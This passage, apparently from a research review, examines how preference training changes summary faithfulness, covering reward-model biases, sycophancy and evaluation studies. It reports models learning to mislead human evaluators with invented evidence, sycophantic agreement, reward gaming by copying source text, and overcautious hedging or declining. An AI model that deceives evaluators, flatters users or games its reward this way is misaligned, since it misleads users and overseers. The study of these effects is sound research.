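Shapira and colleagues point out that training may not strengthen a behavior even if raters prefer it most of the time. Under gentle training, the behavior with the higher average reward becomes more common, and a few large losses can outweigh many small wins in that average. Stronger training weights outputs exponentially by reward, which gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring ones, so a few very high scores can reverse the effect.

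An invented example shows what this could mean for summaries. Suppose a model's summaries of one source are 80% faithful, 18% subtly unsupported and 2% glaringly unsupported. Raters choose a subtle one over a faithful one 60% of the time and a glaring one only 1% of the time. Compared with the faithful summaries, the subtle ones have a reward of +0.41 and the glaring ones −4.60. The average for unsupported summaries is then

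0.9(0.41) + 0.1(−4.60) ≈ −0.09.

Unsupported summaries win 54% of their comparisons with faithful ones but have a slightly lower average reward. With a very heavy penalty, such as *b* = 20, training makes them very slightly rarer. With a lighter penalty of *b* = 1, their share rises from 20% to 25%, while the share with glaring errors falls from 2% to 0.02%. A developer who checked only for glaring errors would therefore miss that the model had become less faithful overall.

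This pattern may be realistic for points the source leaves open, since the StorySumm freelancers missed slight changes of meaning more often than errors about main events. If raters penalize an invented helicopter crash but overlook a missing "might", training should remove the crash but not restore the "might".

More reassuringly, the theorem treats training as reweighting what the starting model already writes, so training can't increase a behavior that never occurs. It can strengthen unsupported readings only if the starting model already produces them, as King and colleagues' football summarizer did without any raters.

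Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have the bias they describe. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

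They then sorted the questions by which kind of response the reward model favored. For each question, they had a supervised fine-tuned model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer sycophantic more often when the reward model favored agreement, and less often when it favored correction. Selecting answers this way puts pressure on the outputs similar to that of training, though the two aren't the same. The result is good evidence that the same procedure can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

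The team also compared a model before and after preference training and found that sycophancy was more common afterward. This is a little surprising, since the rewards favored correction on most of the questions. But as in the invented example, counting questions can hide how strongly the rewards favored one answer on some of them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They offer this as a cause of agreeable answers, but it could also apply to summaries that settle what the source leaves open. Someone who reads the launch source and assumes that the tests went badly might reward a summary for confirming that assumption. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results suggest that such readers exist, and more careful checking might not change their votes.

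### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the sign of the reward determines whether a model learns to guess or abstain, changing the reward for admitting ignorance should be enough to switch it from guessing to abstaining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions. In both versions of the experiment, a right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

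A model that is right with probability *x* can expect 2*x* − 3(1 − *x*) = 5*x* − 3 points from answering. If abstaining loses 3 points, answering is better whenever *x* is above zero, but if abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when *x* is above 60%. The 60% threshold is the same as in the earlier arithmetic on when a summarizer should fill a gap, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 3.

As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining during training guessed more often, while the other abstained more often. Both still tended to answer familiar questions correctly.

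Software assigned these points by checking answers against a key, so the experiment shows how a model responds to a reward, not what raters would reward. In summarizing, the equivalent of the first version would be a rater who considers "the source doesn't say how the tests went" as bad as a wrong answer. A model trained on that rater's choices would risk no greater penalty by writing that the tests failed.

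### Reward models that like high confidence

A trained model responds to the reward model's preferences, which can be much stronger than the raters' own. For example, the hedging results in *Relying on the Unreliable* imply that, with *b* = 1, the raters' slight preference for plain texts over hedged ones would multiply the odds of a plain text by at most about 1.2, and the reward model's preference by about 365.

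Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with an even simpler change. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The prompt explained that the scale ran from 0 to 10. When two identical responses had different numbers, the reward models consistently favored the one with the higher number.

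Favoring high stated confidence is reasonable when the response is good, but the reward models also favored it in bad responses. When the worse response in a pair claimed a confidence of 7 to 10 and the better one claimed 0 to 3, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without the numbers.

Leng and colleagues then compared two models before and after preference training. A Llama 3 model was trained with a reward model, and a Tulu 2 model was trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. On common-sense questions, the earlier, supervised versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high scores. Because each model is compared with its own earlier version, this is better evidence about training than Llama 2's assertiveness.

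In a larger test on six question sets, ordinary training with a reward model generally made answers more accurate. But it also widened the gap between how confident the models said they were and how often they were right.

The bias toward high confidence scores probably didn't come from raters comparing such scores, because preference datasets rarely contain them. The reward models may have generalized from confident wording, or from some other feature that high scores resemble. Either way, preference training can strengthen a tendency that raters never directly chose. The effect on summaries is less clear, because a model could say it was highly confident that Dana hasn't decided, which would still leave the question open.

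### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

The most alarming before-and-after result, which other researchers dispute, is about answering questions on a passage. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a small Llama 2 model questions about long stories and had it choose between a right and a wrong answer, then argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from people's general preferences among chatbot replies.

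Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could see the story on the screen and earned twice as much for a correct decision. After preference training, the model was barely more accurate, but the freelancers agreed with it more often.

| Reward model built from | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after |
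|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Wen and colleagues report that the trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story and to use arguments with subtle causal fallacies. Changing *after* to *because* in the launch summary is the same kind of fallacy. The evaluators had a financial incentive to check the answers but still approved about two-thirds of the wrong ones, so it would be hard to rely on raters to push training in the right direction.

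But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had a serious flaw. They reviewed the code and found that the reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument but not the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained was given such a short piece of each story that it lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. When they reran the experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

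They then repeated the version based on chatbot preferences with the full story available to both models, a newer Llama model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. In that run, however, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or the prompt.

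Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups (the third was about programming) and had no human evaluators, so they haven't shown that people would approve fewer wrong answers after the corrected training. Wen's team told them that the reward model was intentionally not shown the whole story, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen it either. Chandna's team accepts that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but objects to this evidence for how often it happens.

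The flaw is still informative about open points, because a reward model that doesn't receive the story is like a rater who never looks at the source. It can reward "the tests failed" only for how well the sentence reads. OpenAI's summary reward models, like most others, do receive the source text, so Wen and colleagues' percentages probably overstate what happens in ordinary summary training. They may be closer to what happens when the source is too long for anyone to check.

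### Flatter summaries

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries before and after preference training, but it measures their emotional tone, not how they treat open points. The researchers trained two small models on Reddit posts and on CNN and Daily Mail articles, then used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary. They report that the variance of these scores fell by 30% to 40% after training with a reward model and by 25% to 30% after DPO. For example, a supervised model might call a situation "deeply concerning" where the preference-trained one gives a neutral statement.

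*Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also reports a shift toward neutral summaries with both kinds of training.

A neutral tone could hide a speaker's worry without settling anything the speaker left open. "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" is emotionally flat but invents a decision, a cause and a failure. At most, these results show that training on overall preference can change a summary in ways nobody asked for.

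Sentiment variance also moved further from the supervised model's 0.210 as the penalty weight increased. After training, it was 0.184 with a weight of 0.05, 0.121 with 0.1 and 0.073 with 0.2. This is puzzling because a heavier penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the drops to the penalty itself, which they think suppresses rare, emotional words. But the penalty discourages departures from the supervised model, so it should pull those words back toward their original frequency. The drops also come to 12%, 42% and 65%, a much wider range than 30% to 40%. Until someone explains this, the study is weak evidence even about tone.

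### InstructGPT and made-up content

The most relevant comparison is between InstructGPT and GPT-3, because OpenAI's labelers checked for content that wasn't in the source on closed-domain tasks. In these tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it, the output should use only the information supplied. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

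That improvement may not come from preference training, because InstructGPT also had supervised fine-tuning and the paper's headline comparison leaves out the supervised model. A chart in OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), includes it. The chart combines results from models of three sizes and gives InstructGPT's rate as 17.2% rather than the paper's 21%.

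| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Learning from examples had cut the rate to under 8%, and it was more than twice as high in the model that also had preference training. So InstructGPT seems to have lost some of the faithfulness that supervised training had gained. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the pattern was the reverse. The supervised model scored slightly below GPT-3, and only the model that also had preference training improved. The model apparently became more factual about the world and less faithful to its sources. (Preference training doesn't reliably help with facts either. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the usual combination of supervised and preference training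 often produced more false statements.)

One explanation is that OpenAI changed the labelers' instructions. While collecting the training data, it told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeler could therefore prefer a full answer with an unsupported detail to a thin one without it when labeling the training data, but would mark that detail as made up in the evaluation. Closed-domain tasks (summarizing, answering questions from a text and extracting information) also made up less than 9% of the prompts in the comparisons, so the reward model learned mostly from other kinds of tasks.

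But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The supervised model in the chart trained on OpenAI's example outputs 16 times. InstructGPT started from a different supervised model, which trained on them only twice and also on some of GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI kept mixing in that kind of text during preference training so the model wouldn't get worse at other tasks. Both differences could have left InstructGPT closer to GPT-3, which made things up 41% of the time. The supervised model in the chart may also have written shorter answers, with less room for invention, and the published rates don't adjust for length.

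In other comparisons, however, preference training made summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer became far more faithful, largely because it learned to copy from the source, and Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers scored higher on accuracy than their supervised models. The labelers in both studies judged summaries and had instructions that mentioned accuracy, whereas InstructGPT's labelers judged everything from stories to brainstorming. Whether preference training makes a model more or less faithful may therefore depend on the task and the instructions as much as on any general preference for certainty.

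InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much, even when the answer was fairly obvious. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, and went on to discuss the size, weight and density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, so the labelers rewarded hedged answers and the reward model learned to do the same.

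So one round of training produced a model that was too cautious in answering a question about a pumpkin and, by OpenAI's count, added things that weren't in the source more often than the supervised model did. Rewarding humble-sounding answers in general evidently doesn't guarantee that a summary will leave Dana's decision open.

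## Whether a different rating task or reward removes it

A developer who wants summaries to leave unresolved what the source leaves unresolved can give raters a different task, or can reward faithfulness directly and rely less on raters' preferences. Trying either remedy also tests the two views of raters. If raters choose unsupported readings only because they don't notice them, a task that points out those readings should change their choices. If raters like such readings even when they notice them, training for faithfulness should produce summaries they like less.

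Researchers have changed the task in several ways. OpenAI's raters wrote down what a summary meant before they read the source, and Zhang and colleagues scored a clarifying question by the answer it led to. Subbiah and colleagues showed raters a contested claim and a more careful rewrite, and theirs were the only raters who chose between two such readings.

### Marking the unsupported words

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that marks unsupported words in a summary, suggests corrections, and highlights the source sentences that support the rest. For the launch summary, it would ideally mark "because the tests failed" and highlight Dana's remark, so that a rater could see the word "might" in it.

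Four people looked for errors in summaries of BBC articles, with three minutes for each summary. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and the researchers then had it insert errors. The participants found 62.2% of the errors without the tool and 79.4% with it. They were probably better than most raters, because Krishna and colleagues had picked them from 23 candidates for their skill at this task.

In a separate test on real summaries of BBC articles, the tool by itself marked 55% of the unsupported words. If it did as well on the inserted errors, and missed them independently of the participants, the two together should have found

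1 − (1 − 0.622)(1 − 0.55) ≈ 83%.

That is close to the 79.4% they found. So the participants may simply have accepted the tool's marks, and there is no sign that the highlighted evidence helped them find errors the tool missed.

Even so, marking errors could matter a great deal for careless raters. The StorySumm workers from Mechanical Turk noticed roughly 10% of unfaithful summaries, and such raters would choose the unsupported reading 56% of the time by the previous section's partly invented formula. The tool marked an average of 40% of errors across news, medical conversations and Reddit posts. At that rate, raters would notice 46% of errors and choose the unsupported reading 43% of the time. But the tool marked only 22.5% of errors in Reddit posts, and at that rate they would still choose the unsupported reading 49% of the time.

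Nobody in this experiment chose between two summaries. It shows that marks help people notice errors, and the formula assumes the rest.

Letting raters do the marking themselves had no clear benefit in a small trial. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) gave six trained annotators an interface that highlighted every instance of a selected word in the article and the summaries. A rater who selected "failed" in the launch summary would find no match in the source. The agreement score for the best summary was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one.

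The trial changed both the interface and the task, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many as the annotators liked. They had also used the old interface for six months, and agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six said the highlighting was useful, though one never used it. About 64% of the selected words were nouns, so the annotators were probably checking names and topics more than words like "might". Gooding and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and agreement can fall because some raters start to notice errors that others miss.

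### Separate questions and better judges

Another option is to ask about faithfulness separately from other qualities. Roit and colleagues did this when they evaluated one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Their raters answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the summary was comprehensible, supported by the article, informative about what mattered, and concise. Raters who found a summary unsupported had to supply the unsupported phrase.

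These raters found 99% of the BBC's own summary sentences comprehensible but only 24% supported. Clear writing evidently didn't stop them from marking sentences as unsupported. But the result doesn't show how much it helped to ask about support separately, because no second group gave only an overall verdict on the same sentences.

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared several rating tasks, with language models as the raters. Either Llama 3 8B or the larger Llama 3 70B scored summaries by 13 models. The researchers turned the scores into pairs of better and worse summaries. For each version of the task, they trained Llama 3 8B on 92,000 such pairs. People then checked 70 summaries from each trained model.

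| Feedback used in training | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% |
| One overall score, small judge | 86.8% | 66.9% |
| One overall score, large judge | 94.7% | 67.5% |
| Three separate scores, large judge | 92.5% | 66.4% |
| Checks of each sentence and key fact, large judge | 98.0% | 69.7% |

The small judge's overall scores made the summarizer less faithful and more complete, while the large judge's overall scores made it more faithful. Only the judge's ability had changed, so we would expect this result if the problem lies in noticing errors. Checking every sentence helped most. Separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the judge still gave most summaries by recent models high marks.

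With 70 summaries per model, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. A language model may also overlook an error for different reasons than a person in a hurry would.

### Which comparisons to learn from

A developer can also keep the ordinary rating task but train the reward model on only some of the comparisons it produces. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, all from OpenAI's Reddit data. One set had the highest agreement among raters, one had the lowest, one mixed the two in about the original proportions, and one was a random sample. They compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries.

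| Comparisons used | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

(The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.)

The reward model trained on the mixed set best predicted raters' choices on new comparisons, but its scores tracked factual consistency much less well than the high-agreement model's did. A developer choosing the model that best matched the raters would therefore have chosen one that was worse at recognizing faithful summaries.

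Perhaps raters agree most when one summary contains an obvious mistake, so a reward model learns about mistakes from those comparisons. But training only on them would probably exclude cases where a summary drops a "might", which some raters notice and others don't. The difference may also be partly luck, because Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random and mixed sets had much the same spread of agreement, yet the reward models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35, respectively. They tested the summarizers trained with these reward models only for word overlap with human summaries, so it isn't known whether any of them became more faithful.

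### Rewarding entailment

Roit and colleagues trained their summarizer without human preferences. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the article supported the summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. The usual penalty kept the summarizer close to the supervised model.

With a light penalty, the share of summaries that raters judged fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. Although summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18, raters said more often that they covered what mattered (78%, up from 62%). Raters also said more often that they were concise (61%, up from 35%). This counts somewhat against the view that raters like unsupported readings. However, the same people answered all the questions about a summary, so finding an invented detail may have lowered their other ratings of it.

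The classifier passed 95% of these summaries, far more than the raters did. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling a man the Irish ambassador, which he was, when the article gave no job title. The classifier usually accepted additions of this kind, and training can't remove unsupported readings that the reward doesn't detect.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary became acceptable to the classifier as a version of the summarizer was trained with a heavier penalty. In 27, the summarizer had dropped a detail. For example, two people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death became two people who had been arrested. In another 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. Afghan forces that "have repelled an advance", according to officials, became forces that "have been battling" the Taliban. This change avoids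 asserting a victory but also omits the officials' claim of one.

The launch source shows why a strict entailment reward encourages this. In the lighter version of Roit and colleagues' training, the entailment reward had a weight of 0.9 and the penalty a weight of 0.1. Dividing both by 0.9 gives *b* ≈ 0.11 in the previous section's formula. The reward is a logarithm, so the formula multiplies each summary's old probability, before rescaling, by

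exp(log(P(entailed))/*b*) = P(entailed)⁹.

Suppose the model can write four summaries. The classifier scores and starting shares below are invented.

| Summary | P(entailed) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" | 0.35 | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| "Dana said the launch may have to wait after the test results; no date yet" | 0.90 | 60% | 56% |
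| "Dana said the launch might have to wait after the test results" | 0.99 | 10% | 22% |
| "Dana talked about the launch" | 0.99 | 10% | 22% |

Training almost eliminates the false story. It also more than doubles the share of the copied sentence, which keeps the "might" but omits that there is no date, and the share of the empty sentence, which omits the possible delay. A manager who reads "Dana talked about the launch" won't look for whoever broke the tests, but also has no reason to ask about a delay. The classifier gives the empty sentence the highest score because entailment tests only what a summary includes.

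### Copying and saying less

Copying had already inflated earlier faithfulness results. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples by how much the summaries reused the source's words, then trained a separate summarizer on each quarter, without any special training for faithfulness. On news headlines, the summarizer trained on the quarter that reused least was faithful 72% of the time, compared with 89% for the one trained on the quarter that reused most.

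These models show how much faithfulness a system could gain from copying alone. One earlier method, which ignored the training examples the model predicted worst, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the source from 76% to 80%. Interpolating between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the method gained nothing beyond what copying would explain. The trade-off can be avoided. Ladhak and colleagues got 84.2% faithfulness with only 65% of words from the source by generating several summaries and choosing the least copied one that a classifier labeled faithful.

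With newer models and stronger training, the effect can be extreme. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a checker found supported. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, and the checker accepts copied sentences at rate *s*c and the model's own at rate *s*a, the reward is

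*R* = *s*a + ρ(*s*c − *s*a).

Sentences copied from the source nearly always pass, so a model can raise its score by copying more, even if the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. Qwen3.5-9B did this, and the usual defenses against copying led to other problems.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Answer length | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
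| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| Plus a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% |
| Plus a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

After training, the model that scored 98.9% gave 27.6% of the expected answers, down from 45.5%. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions, and about two-thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them. Declining would be right if someone asked how Dana's tests went, but the untrained model had answered most of these questions from the same passages.

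### Keeping the content

If training for faithfulness also removes content, people may like the summaries less for reasons unrelated to certainty. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* probably shows this. Its method generates pairs of very similar summaries of each source and scores them with two automatic metrics. It discards the pairs on which the metrics disagree, about 30% of them, and trains on the rest.

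BART, the oldest and smallest of the four models tested, gained the most. On BBC articles, its score from AlignScore, a separate checker, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. GPT-J, from 2021, gained 16.1 points there, and the newer models gained between 0.7 and 2.6. But ChatGPT, which favored more detailed summaries in this study, chose the new summaries only 39% to 51% of the time over those from the ordinary supervised or instruction-tuned versions, and 39% to 43% of the time over those from models trained on human preferences.

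The same study also compared models before and after ordinary training on human preferences. On Reddit posts, this training lowered AlignScore for all three models tested, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART but only from 91.4 to 90.2 for a small Llama 3 model. Scores from a second consistency checker, FactCC, also fell for those two models but rose slightly for the third, GPT-J. These results fit the claim that raters' choices can make summaries less faithful, though longer summaries would also have more room for error.

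Pham and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness without losing content. Their reward credits a sentence only if the model wrote most of it instead of copying it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training also compares individual sentences, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

Across four models and five collections of questions, this training reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller drop on one model, from 33% of sentences unsupported to 25%. Two language models judging whole answers rated the trained and untrained models' answers about equally. People preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the old ones in 12, with no preference in the rest. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that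 people liked answers less for having fewer unsupported sentences. Together with the ChatGPT verdicts, it suggests that losing content lowers approval more than losing certainty does.

The method still has a weakness on points the source leaves open, because it gives no reward for declining to answer. The trained models declined less often, even when the passages contained no answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. A statement like "The source doesn't say how the tests went" would earn a reward only if the checker counted a statement about what the source omits as supported by the source.

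Training can also target just the unsupported words in a summary. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark unsupported phrases in more than 100,000 model-written summaries. In the steadiest of their three methods, each marked word to which the model gives probability *p* adds −log(1 − *p*) to the quantity that training minimizes. A marked word such as "failed" adds 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 0.1 if the probability is 10%.

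The gains were modest. On everyday chats, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score was 4.75 out of 5, up from 4.58 when it was trained on faithful summaries alone. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these scores, and the study reports no human preferences or measure of coverage.

In one of its examples, the source leaves open whether Pam sent Robert an address. She asks him to pick up some balloons, he tells her to text him the address, and she answers, "Bless you!" The ordinary model wrote that Robert provided the address. The model trained with the steadiest method correctly wrote that he asked for it. Another method scored slightly higher overall on this model (4.76), but the model trained with it wrote that Pam provided the address.

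Rewarding completeness along with faithfulness should discourage omission, but rewarding one quality alone can worsen another. When Song and colleagues rewarded only completeness, the share of sentences rated faithful by automatic checks fell from 86.4% to 84.6%. When they rewarded only conciseness, the share of key facts covered fell from 58% to 49%. Rewarding faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together improved all three, with almost no increase in copying. However, the key facts used in the automatic checks came from existing reference summaries. If the reference for the launch source left out the possible delay, a summary could leave it out too without lowering its completeness score.

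A reward could also directly measure whether a summary preserves the source's certainty, which Belem and colleagues argue deserves attention alongside factuality. Their GPT-5.4 mini judge, used as a reward, could penalize "postponed" for raising the certainty and an overly doubtful rewrite for lowering it. But they validated the judge only on pairs that make the same underlying claim, so it would have nothing to compare if the summary never mentioned the delay. To keep Dana's "might", a reward would have to count the undecided delay among the facts a summary must include.
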